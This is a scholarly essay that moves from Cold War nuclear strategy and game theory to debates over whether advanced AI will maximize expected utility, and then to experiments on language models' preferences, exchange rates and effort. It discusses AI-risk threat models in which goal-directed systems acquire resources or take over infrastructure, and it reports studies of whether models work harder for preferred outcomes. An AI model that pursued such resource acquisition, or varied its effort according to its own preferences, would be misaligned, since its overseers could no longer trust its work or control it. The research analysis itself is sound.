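Her account of the logic is more convincing than her account of the cause. She herself traces Carter's conversion to the doctrine of James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, and an official could adopt that doctrine without having seen a payoff table. She also says Schelling settled on the prisoner's dilemma as the best model of the nuclear standoff. But in his 1958 analysis, both sides most prefer that neither attacks, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when the chance of a mistaken attack is high on both sides.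 Wilson notes that nuclear war would be all but inevitable in a world that was strictly a prisoner's dilemma, which Schelling never believed.

### The strategists' replies

The strategists' most direct answer was that governments had to make decisions even without data from a nuclear war. The Air Force, for example, had to base its bombers somewhere. Wohlstetter complained in turn that scientists who gave opinions on nuclear war at the Pugwash conferences, a series of international meetings on disarmament, had done no empirical study of the military operations involved. Green replied that Kahn's use of computers had not made his work any more empirical than the opinions of Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons.

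The answer has some force, because a person who refuses to model a decision still has to decide, usually on assumptions that nobody has written down. The need to decide justifies using the best available estimate, but it doesn't make that estimate more accurate. Officials can act on an analyst's guess while remembering that it is a guess.

The strategists could also say that their models had exposed real dangers. Their best example is the vulnerability of forces on the ground. Schelling pointed out that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of survival, because the same number is left afterwards. He also concluded, oddly, that each country should want its enemy's retaliatory force to be safe, since an enemy that has less to fear from a first strike has less reason to launch one. He thought a country should even pay to improve the enemy's warning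 system if necessary, just as a business partner might buy a padlock for a colleague who cannot afford one, so that neither can empty their joint safe alone. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) presents such cooperation as part of a sound military policy rather than a retreat from one.

The case of accidental war is less clear. By late 1957 the Strategic Air Command was putting up to a third of its bombers on 15-minute alert. In April 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether Soviet leaders might mistake an American response to a false alarm for an attack. The same month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how two bomber fleets, each sent up by a false alarm, might meet over the Arctic and each conclude that war had begun. Wilson, who recounts both episodes, says Schelling combined existing worries. Dulles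 and Gromyko had seen the danger without using algebra, and Schelling added an explanation of how a more sensitive warning system could increase it.

Wilson also reports that other strategists applied the word "stability" to basing policies they had settled on years before. Schelling said late in life that no theoretical contribution to security studies had depended at all on game theory. If so, it is wrong to blame game theory for misleading strategists or to credit it with their discoveries.

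### The bombing of North Vietnam

Schelling later wrote about force as a way of bargaining, in which one side inflicts pain gradually and the other can stop it by giving way. Historians disagree about whether this influenced the American bombing of North Vietnam, which began in earnest in 1965. One argument that it did is that the Johnson administration raised the pressure in steps and paused to see how Hanoi would respond. Another, which Fred Kaplan stresses, is that John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official who helped plan the campaign, was a friend of Schelling's and consulted him. *The Science of Strategy* also refers readers to Stephen Peter Rosen's critical 1982 study of the wider shift towards treating military force as a tool of coercion.

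Kaplan's own account contains much of the case against the claim that Schelling shaped the bombing campaign. When McNaughton asked what the United States should demand of Hanoi through the bombing, he and Schelling struggled to think of anything that North Vietnam could quickly and visibly stop doing. Schelling advised that if the bombing had not worked within about three weeks, it never would, but it continued for more than three years. President Johnson also had reasons for restraint that did not come from Schelling, including the fear that China would enter the war. Schelling may well have given officials a way to describe their actions, but there is little evidence that he changed them.

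### Testing a theory of a war that did not happen

The absence of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union is weak evidence that deterrence worked. If the risk of war was 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without one was about 67 percent. At 0.1 percent a year it was 96 percent, and at 5 percent it was 13 percent. Forty years of peace therefore make the 5 percent risk less plausible, but they barely help to choose between the other two, which differ by a factor of ten. They also do not show that deterrence kept the peace, since it may be that neither government ever wanted to attack.

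In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Scouras (2021) observes that most published estimates of the risk rest on intuition or very simple analysis. The book, which he edited, examines four ways to do better: historical case studies, structured questioning of experts, the engineering method of adding up chains of possible failures, and the theory of complex systems. The historical evidence has changed considerably since the 1950s. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo while American ships were dropping depth charges, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The story became public only in 2002. Scouras thinks such close calls were arguably more likely to lead to nuclear use than the deliberate surprise attack that preoccupied planners. If so, the false-alarm model described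 the danger better than the calculated strike in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" did.

Close calls are hard to interpret, however. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, draws the opposite lesson from the same kind of history. He argues in the journal Inference that technical, procedural and human barriers worked, and that luck need not explain the outcome. He adds that John von Neumann had believed nuclear war to be certain. The disagreement is about how likely the barriers were to fail. A list of occasions on which they held cannot settle it without some idea of how many more people would have had to make the wrong choice for the barriers to fail.

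Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear weapons, has argued that the failures of deterrence are clear while its successes are speculative. Much of his evidence concerns cities, from medieval Samarkand to Hamburg, whose destruction did not lead to surrender. Culp, in *A Critical Examination of "The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence"*, objects that deterrence is about deciding not to attack in the first place. Leaders who have lost a city in a long war know more, and have suffered more, than leaders deciding whether to start one. Evidence about whether leaders surrender helps predict whether they would attack only if the two decisions are alike, and the research on how wars end that Culp reviews suggests they are not.

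Archives and interviews offer a better test, because the surprise-attack game also has implications for crises that don't end in war. If the game describes real governments, leaders whose forces are vulnerable should feel more pressure to strike first in a crisis, and historians can look for signs of that pressure. Tertrais cites interviews after the Cold War in which senior Soviet officials said their political leaders had never discussed launching a first strike. Former officials have reasons to say this even if it is false, and they may not have been present at every conversation. But their testimony bears directly on *p*, the probability of attack, which RAND's analysts in the 1950s had to supply themselves.

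## Coherence theorems and the claim that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

An analyst had to guess a Soviet leader's payoffs and beliefs before RAND's game models could be used to give advice. Some AI theorists have made an argument that seems to need no such guesses. They hold that an advanced AI system, whatever it wants, will behave as if it maximizes expected utility, because any other way of choosing would sometimes make it give up things it values and get nothing back. If they are right, the maximizing agent in formal models reasonably represents future AI systems, and researchers can know this before anyone has built one.

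### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The traveller who chose between London, Singapore and Cairo could have utilities only because her choices were consistent with one another. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem specifies how consistent they must be. Its usual modern form has four axioms about preferences among lotteries:

1. **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
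2. **Transitivity.** If she likes London at least as much as Singapore, and Singapore at least as much as Cairo, she likes London at least as much as Cairo.
3. **Continuity.** If she prefers London to Singapore and Singapore to Cairo, then some lottery between London and Cairo is better than Singapore, and some other lottery between them is worse.
4. **Independence.** If she prefers London to Singapore, she also prefers a coin toss between London and Cairo to a coin toss between Singapore and Cairo. The same goes for any other third destination and any odds short of certainty.

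Her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding a million to each changes none of her choices. She need not think in numbers, because the theorem concerns only whether an observer could model her choices this way.

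It does not follow that anything bad happens to those who violate the axioms. To show that violations are costly, people use a different kind of argument, the money pump.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. Starting with A, it pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. It now has A again and $3 less.

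If it had refused every trade, it would have kept both A and its money. Decision theorists call its strategy dominated, meaning that another available strategy does better in some respect it cares about and no worse in any other. Such losses can happen without a swindler. In an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, retold in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and wastes a lot of money on taxis between them.

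Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, extended the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more lives with the same money. Once he has eliminated every such mistake, his spending will look as if he puts a consistent price on a life, apart from a few purchases too large for his budget, even if he finds pricing lives repugnant.

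Yudkowsky also has a case against violations of independence, adapted from a well-known experiment. Offered either $1 million for certain or a 90 percent chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered either a 50 percent chance of $1 million or a 45 percent chance of $5 million, most go for the $5 million. No utility function *u* fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, taking the certain million implies

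*u*($1m) > 0.9 × *u*($5m),

while preferring the 45 percent chance implies

0.45 × *u*($5m) > 0.5 × *u*($1m).

Doubling both sides of the last line gives the opposite of the line before it.

To turn the inconsistency into a loss, Yudkowsky adds a coin toss and a switch. If the player loses the toss, she gets nothing. If she wins, she gets whichever prize the switch is set to, a certain $1 million or a 90 percent chance of $5 million. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the toss, she is choosing between a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of $5 million. She prefers the second, so she pays a penny to move the switch. If she wins the toss, she can have $1 million for certain, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. She has then spent two pennies, and the switch is where it started. If she loses the toss, she has spent one penny and gets nothing.

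She could escape by resolving before the toss to leave the switch alone afterwards. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that his examples are intuitive reasons to think such a theorem should exist, not proofs of it.

### From avoiding losses to maximizing

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that self-improving AI systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In his talk on the paper (Self-Aware Systems, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, 2009), he described a machine that wants to play both chess and checkers and so must decide how much weight to give each. He cited the expected utility theorem as the reason to think the weights will take the form of a utility function.

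Yudkowsky's conclusion is more guarded. He offers expected utility as an "interim answer" to what an advanced machine would look like, by default and at least approximately, if people couldn't see its choices undoing one another. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computing. But he argues that a powerful machine's remaining mistakes may be too subtle for people to notice, in which case they may as well model it as coherent. He takes this view partly because he sees no rival theory with comparable support.

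Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the reasoning that both men inspired so that each premise is visible:

1. If an agent's preferences violate one of the axioms, someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. An advanced AI system will not be open to sure losses of this kind.
3. So its preferences will satisfy the axioms.
4. So, by the theorem, it will behave as if it maximizes expected utility.

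Only the move from 3 to 4 is a theorem. The claim that advanced AI will avoid sure losses is a bridge principle, usually supported by the argument that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent and that a competent system doesn't waste its resources. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, objects that an AI system would not necessarily become a maximizer just because other agents could exploit it. Omohundro accepted that real agents can be only approximately rational.

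### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley looked up the results that AI safety writers had been calling coherence theorems. He took the term to mean a theorem showing that an agent will be liable to follow dominated strategies unless an observer can represent it as maximizing expected utility. He concluded that there are none. The results that people cite show other things:

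| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit an expected-utility model | Whether an agent that violates the axioms loses anything |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | What its preferences must be like |
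| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | What its preferences must be like |
| Wald's complete class theorem | An agent with complete and transitive preferences avoids dominated strategies only by maximizing expected utility | Whether its preferences are complete |

In Yudkowsky's example of a Dutch book, someone thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads and a 70 percent chance of landing tails. She is offered a trade of one apple for a bet that returns 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. She values the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple. This is a good reason to have probabilities that add up to 1, but it has no bearing on whether she can rank apples against holidays.

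Wald's theorem comes closest to the result required for the argument, and Yudkowsky names it as the real argument behind his examples. It does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete.

An agent that has to choose between two options may still lack a preference between them, and it can lack one in two ways. A person who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if someone adds a dollar to it. A person who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second attitude a preferential gap. Completeness allows indifference but rules out preferential gaps. The economist Robert Aumann questioned the axiom as early as 1962.

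### An agent with a gap that loses nothing

Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B. The agent holds A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The agent has no preference against this, so it may accept. The trader then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept for the same reason. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

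Thornley's solution is for the agent never to take an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has traded A for B then refuses to trade B for A−. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B. It ends up with A or B, and it doesn't prefer any option it could have had to either of them.

No utility function fits this agent. Fitting one would mean treating each gap as a tie, so that *u*(A) = *u*(B) and *u*(B) = *u*(A−). Then *u*(A) would equal *u*(A−), but the agent prefers A to A−. So an agent can avoid sure losses without being an expected-utility maximizer.

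Thornley's proof that the rule always works in this way assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can predict its own later choices. Commenters objected that real agents seldom know what is coming. Suppose a man turns down a good job for a business venture that he can't rank against it. The venture fails, and the only offer he has left is a slightly worse job than the first. Under the rule as stated, he would refuse it and stay unemployed, although he would rather work. The rule needs amending for cases that involve luck, but that doesn't restore the original argument, which requires every agent with a gap to be open to a sure loss.

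### Replies to Thornley

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness with a money pump in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). His pump, which goes back to Ruth Chang, is the sequence from A to B to A−. The agent can go through it without acting against a preference, and Gustafsson counts this against the preferences. But the agent can also stop at either step without acting against a preference, so this pump, unlike the cycle of A, B and C, doesn't force a loss. To reach his conclusion, Gustafsson needs further principles about how a rational agent behaves in a sequence of choices. One commenter took the idea to be that an agent should stay out of a situation in which it could end up worse off but not better off, and found this unconvincing because the agent can enter the situation and then choose well.

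Gustafsson's argument is also about what rationality requires. To use it to predict what advanced AI systems will do, even someone who accepts his principles must assume that these systems will choose without regard to options they have already turned down. A system with a memory could easily violate that assumption. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms rely on completeness, so if completeness fails, those axioms lose their support as well.

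Other commenters rejected Thornley's definition. They thought the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem was plainly a coherence theorem, and preferred Yudkowsky's looser description, in which such theorems show that an agent that avoids harming itself in a particular way must be consistent in a corresponding way. One of them gave this example. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap between states of the world, and no series of swaps that returns it to its starting state can extract money from it. If it would pay to move from the first state to the second, and from the second to the third, it would demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise the three swaps would form a money pump.

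This is a real theorem, as Thornley agreed, but it shows only that the agent's preferences contain no cycles. It assumes that the agent has a price for every swap, which makes its preferences complete. The commenter acknowledged this, but argued that an English summary of a theorem can't list every assumption. That is a fair defence of most summaries, but a weaker one here, because completeness is the assumption a critic has most reason to doubt. Once the two had clarified their terms, they agreed about what had and hadn't been proved.

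A more substantial reply is that decision theory concerns outward behaviour. An observer who sees Thornley's agent swap A for B and then refuse A− can say that it values B at least as much as A. On this view, the gap is only a detail of how the agent works internally. Bales suspects that the case for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model what an AI system does, though he doesn't argue the point in detail. But the same agent, starting with B, might have swapped it for A−, and the observer would then have inferred the opposite ranking. The observer can fit a utility function afterwards, but which function fits depends on the order of the offers.

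### A theorem without trades

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a small coherence theorem that involves no trades. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. In their version, each action leads to one definite next state, and only the final state has any value.

Suppose a house has a kitchen, a study and a hall, each opening onto the other two, and an agent's policy is always to stay in the room where it starts. When it starts in the kitchen, staying is optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the study and the hall. The same reasoning applies to the other two rooms, so the policy is optimal only if all three have equal value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, in general, the policies that are optimal only when all final states have equal value are exactly those whose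 choices conflict, directly or through a chain of other choices, over all the final states.

The objection that nobody will money-pump AI systems doesn't apply to this theorem, because its model has no traders. Wentworth and Lorell say the theorem extends to nearly optimal agents, whose choices can conflict only over states of nearly equal value. They call it a toy theorem mainly because it involves no uncertainty. It therefore can't show that an agent must weight utilities by probabilities, and they note that the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

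It also doesn't answer Thornley's argument. An agent with preferential gaps between all three rooms can stay where it is and lose nothing by its own standards. Wentworth and Lorell hold that coherence is about revealed preferences, which an observer infers from an agent's choices, and that almost any agent has them. This is true, but if the inconsistency exists only in the observer's interpretation, the agent has no reason of its own to correct it.

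### Any behaviour maximizes something

Wentworth and Lorell exclude rewards along the way, because if the modeller can choose those freely, every policy is optimal for some set of them. Staying put, for example, would be optimal for an agent rewarded for every minute it stayed in the same room. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had already based an objection on this freedom to choose rewards in 2018.

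Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the argument with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. A utility function over whole histories of the world can assign 1 if the creature makes the twitch it in fact makes at each moment, and 0 otherwise. The creature perfectly maximizes the expected value of this function. The agent in the money pump also maximizes expected utility if it wanted C at noon, B at one o'clock and A at two, and thought each change worth the price. Similarly, we don't usually consider people exploited by an airline when they pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home.

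Even if Thornley were wrong and every step of the argument held, the conclusion that an advanced AI maximizes some utility function would not rule out any behaviour. A machine that takes over a power station and one that merely twitches both maximize some utility function. Shah's objection is separate from Thornley's because he grants that the agent maximizes something but denies that this implies anything about danger.

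Wentworth and Lorell think this criticism usually reflects ignorance of what coherence is about. They make an exception for Shah, who says he knew the point was misleading in isolation and was using it to make a different one. They say the relevant question is whether a system maximizes utility over some specified set of things, such as the state of the world at a later date. In their model, the results are interesting when an agent acts now to influence something far in the future.

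The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Shah argued against inferring danger merely from the premise that a system is intelligent, and Wentworth and Lorell add a premise about what the system cares about, which is the bridge principle in their version. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligent system to be among those that satisfy this premise. One possible reason is that developers increasingly train AI systems by scoring results, such as whether a program works, and this may produce systems that care about results. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on facts about training rather than on a coherence theorem.

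### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. Risk depends on which behaviour is likely, and a consideration can make some behaviours more or less likely without ruling any out. She also argues that a system's behaviour can look coherent while its actual preferences conflict.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could always invent a utility function that makes this sequence optimal. But suppose two preferences inside the program produce the behaviour, one for better memberships and one for saving money, and their weights shift from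 one choice to the next. Then the program has a reason, by its own standards, to make the weights consistent, and doing so will change its behaviour.

Under this pressure, the system might reform itself, its developers might correct or discard wasteful versions, or less wasteful systems might outcompete it. Grace expects reform to leave a system close to where it started. If it sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one exact sequence of trades. She also thinks that a more coherent system will usually pursue its goals more effectively, because it no longer works against itself, and so will pose at least slightly more risk.

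This argument is better than the one it replaces, and it claims less. It needs the bridge principle that AI systems contain something like preferences, separate from their behaviour, and that they or their makers can detect conflicts and fix them. Grace says she doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture have not made humans coherent, and people still insist on the inconsistent choices in the $5 million experiment. She concludes only that something pushes advanced AI towards being goal-directed, not that it will be.

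### What it would cost an AI to be coherent

Bales thinks this pressure is unlikely to turn AI systems fully into expected utility maximizers. He argues that even the claim that every violation of the axioms leads to a sure loss fails, because nobody has produced a true money pump for continuity. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a terrible outcome, however small its probability. That may be odd, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent avoids the risk in return for its penny. An AI system designed to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people.

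He spends more time on whether advanced AI would avoid the sure losses that do exist. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

A majority of a board can prefer X to Y while a majority prefers Y to Z and a majority prefers Z to X. In principle, someone could money-pump the board. Boards still vote, presumably because this seldom happens or because voting has other advantages.

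An AI system might be in the same position. It loses nothing from a money pump that nobody runs, and a swindler who wanted its money could lie to it, as swindlers do to people, even if its preferences were consistent. Making its preferences consistent also takes computing, as well as effort that developers could spend on making the system better at analyzing the stock market. Bales also imagines a system with cyclical preferences that is designing its successor. If the successor has consistent preferences, it will lack one of the original's preferences and may pay for a change that the original considers a change for the worse. The original therefore has some reason to leave the cycle in place.

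These considerations show that complete immunity to exploitation may take more effort than it is worth, but not that advanced systems will be badly incoherent. Bales doesn't claim that they will be. He expects competition and development to push AI towards behaving like a maximizer, mainly in situations that it often faces or in which others are likely to exploit it.

Bales agrees with Shah that even this would tell us little unless we knew something about the system's utility function. Researchers could look for evidence about that function in how developers train present systems, or argue that capable agents tend to have simple goals. But the argument would then depend on a good deal of information about AI systems, when it originally needed none. Bales suggests that knowing which goals an AI system is likely to have may be more useful than the formalism. He would keep expected utility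 as one model among several. Researchers have begun measuring the preferences of language models to study how strong the push towards coherence is in actual systems.

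## Tests of whether language models behave as if they had a utility function

Researchers can test whether an AI system's choices fit a utility function by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether a single ranking accounts for its answers. They don't need to settle the argument over money pumps first. Language models are convenient subjects because researchers can ask them the same question thousands of times.

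### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran this test on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually gave the model each prompt ten times, and also swapped the order of the options in case it tended to pick whichever came first. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the pairs likely to be most informative.

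A language model may choose the kayak over a horse in only seven tries out of ten. To allow for this, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next. The utility of outcome *x* follows a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

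where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the kayak has a mean of 1, the horse has a mean of 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 0.5 and the kayak wins 69 percent of the time.

They scored coherence in three main ways. As a proxy for completeness, they measured how decisively a model chose and whether its choice stayed the same when the presentation changed. For transitivity, they estimated how often three outcomes formed a cycle. They also checked how well the fitted utilities predicted comparisons left out of the fit. All three scores improved with capability, measured by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for answers chosen by coin flip.

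A model can have transitive preferences among definite outcomes without maximizing expected utility, so the team also asked about lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of $100. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. This was also true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with an election.

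### What a good fit shows

These tests could have failed, because Mazeika and colleagues fixed the list of outcomes in advance and allowed only two numbers for each. Under those limits, a utility function would have fitted random answers badly, whereas a utility function over whole histories of the world can fit any behaviour, as Shah pointed out. The results are therefore evidence that the answers of capable language models follow a fairly stable ranking.

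The ranking may still have little to do with what the models would act to bring about. An antiques expert asked which of two vases is worth more might give answers that fit a single scale almost perfectly, even if she had no wish to own any of the vases. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value, and could give consistent answers from that information alone. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resembled one another more closely, and suggested that overlapping training data was the reason. They consider this more serious than an ordinary bias in the data, because utilities have enough structure to guide action. They could also predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. This shows that the model contains the information, but so would a model that had only learned what people value.

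Small models may also contradict themselves because they misunderstand the descriptions. If so, part of the improvement with scale comes from better reading comprehension.

The evidence on completeness is weaker than that on transitivity, because a model that must reply "A" or "B" has no way to indicate a preferential gap. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns it into a tie, and doing so did make the utilities fit better.

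But Thornley's agent with a gap could give the same answers. If GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000, it should take the money in both orders at $3,001. If it kept answering "A" up to $8,000, that would look more like a gap. The example doesn't include the amounts in between.

### Changing the order, the wording and the task

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the rankings depended on presentation by translating the questions, introducing typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long software logs. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

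Other studies found less stability. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term rewards. Changing the option labels from a/b to x/y had almost no effect on most models at some time horizons. The order of the options mattered far more for some models, and the worst gave the same answer in both orders less than 10 percent of the time. Under that study's interpretation, a model whose choice flips with the order isn't expressing a preference, whereas Mazeika and colleagues would count it as indifferent. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the choice of prompt could also make a preference appear or disappear when models chose between names, cities or numbers. Models seemed to favour the first option when prompts were phrased as commands.

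Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead had five models make the same choices during different tasks: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or no task at all. They collected more than 1.2 million decisions. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. In about 80 percent of trials, the model gave the same answer whichever order the countries were listed in. Using only those trials, the team compared each pair of tasks for each model and trait, and found a statistically significant difference in 37 percent of the comparisons. The choices of the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed least between tasks and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most, the opposite of what one would expect if stable preferences came automatically with capability.

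A second experiment used 50 outcomes and the same kind of utility model as Mazeika and colleagues. When the task changed, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but the order within categories often didn't, and exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. The best-known result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A change of that size would turn this rate of 10 to 1 into about 25 to 1 or 4 to 1.

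Exchange rates are fragile partly because of how researchers calculate them. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of *N* units of a good as *a* ln *N* + *b*. If two goods have the same *a*, the number of units of one that equals a unit of the other is

e^((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*).

A modest change in *b* therefore multiplies the exchange rate, even if it leaves the ranking alone.

A defender of stable utilities could reply that these tasks change what the model is choosing. When it writes a video script, it has to speak as the user, so doing the job well includes picking the option that suits the script. A person can likewise write differently for a newspaper and for a friend without changing her values. This reply is fair, but it applies equally to the bare question, which is also a task with an expected kind of answer. Anyone who says that the bare question reveals a model's true values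 needs a reason for preferring it to the other tasks.

Some evidence also points to stability. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) asked nine open-weight models about flights, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable choices settled quickly and remained stable when the wording and order changed. But the models disagreed substantially with one another at every scale. This is in tension with the convergence reported in *Utility Engineering*, though people may agree more in what they write about poverty than in what they write about restaurants.

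### Whether the rankings affect the work

Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. These answers are better evidence than another forced choice, but they are still only descriptions of hypothetical behaviour.

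Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when their work would bring about an outcome they prefer. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fit. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, as if for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome went with which.

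The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 48.7 to 53.6 percent), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task improved reliably. The models could do better, however. When Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal stressing the importance of doing well, the entries won 76.8 percent of the time, and 25 of the 28 combinations improved reliably. Telling a model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" also helped.

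These comparisons make it unlikely that insensitive judges or tasks with no room for improvement explain the result. But the experiment doesn't show that outcomes never matter. When success would fund something harmful, the entry won only 40.5 percent of the time against one with no sponsor. This may be because Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models not to assist. In three of the four sets of outcomes, even a low-ranked prize saved lives, so the difference between prizes may have been too small to change a model's effort.

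Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted the donation advice they gave and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A preference can evidently influence a decision about its own subject without acting as a general incentive. The argument for AI risk requires something closer to a general incentive, because in that argument a system acquires money or computing power for the sake of some further outcome.

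Mazeika and colleagues looked for a simple version of this means–end structure. They wrote 20 scenarios in which earlier states led to good or bad endings with stated probabilities. The more capable the model, the more it valued the earlier states according to where they led. The pattern broke down when the team made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work lower the chance of promotion. So the models' answers take account of familiar causes and effects, but they don't show whether a model would pursue the means.

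### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, started from failures instead of preferences. An AI system that repeatedly makes the same mistake might be pursuing the wrong goal. One that makes a different mistake each time is harder to describe as pursuing anything. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

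error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its results around that average. The researchers called the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

For example, suppose a model writes code that must pass one test, and passes in a share *p* of its attempts. With a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The error-incoherence, which is the variance share of the error, is therefore *p*. Because it describes the kind of errors a model makes and not how often it makes them, it is 0 for a model that always fails and 90 percent for a model that passes nine times in ten.

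The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. The variance share rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer tasks were generally harder, but in the one-test example a lower pass rate would reduce the variance share, so that effect can't explain the rise. When the team split the attempts at each question by length, the longer half also had a much higher variance share, with similar accuracy.

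Longer reasoning may accompany a higher variance share without causing it. When the team gave models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. A model that happens to think for longer than usual may have got stuck.

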